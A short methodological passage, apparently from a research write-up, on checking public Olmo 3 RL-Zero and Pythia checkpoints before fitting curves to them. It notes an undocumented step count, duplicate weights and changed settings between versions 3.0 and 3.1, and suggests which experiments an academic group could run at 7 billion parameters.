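Public checkpoints need checking before anyone fits a curve to them. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) leaves the final Olmo 3 RL-Zero model off the step axis because it has no documented step number, only a lower limit of 1,900. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one Pythia model because of duplicate weights, so comparing the files is a sensible precaution. The RL-Zero 3.0 and 3.1 series also can't be joined into one long run because, as *Olmo 3* reports, version 3.1 raised the answer limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and changed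 the loss calculation slightly.

Researchers can use these checkpoints to run the fixed-text comparisons, collect the models' own answers, repeat the fits and run the steering tests. A matched supervised run would still require new training, but an academic group should be able to do this at 7 billion parameters.
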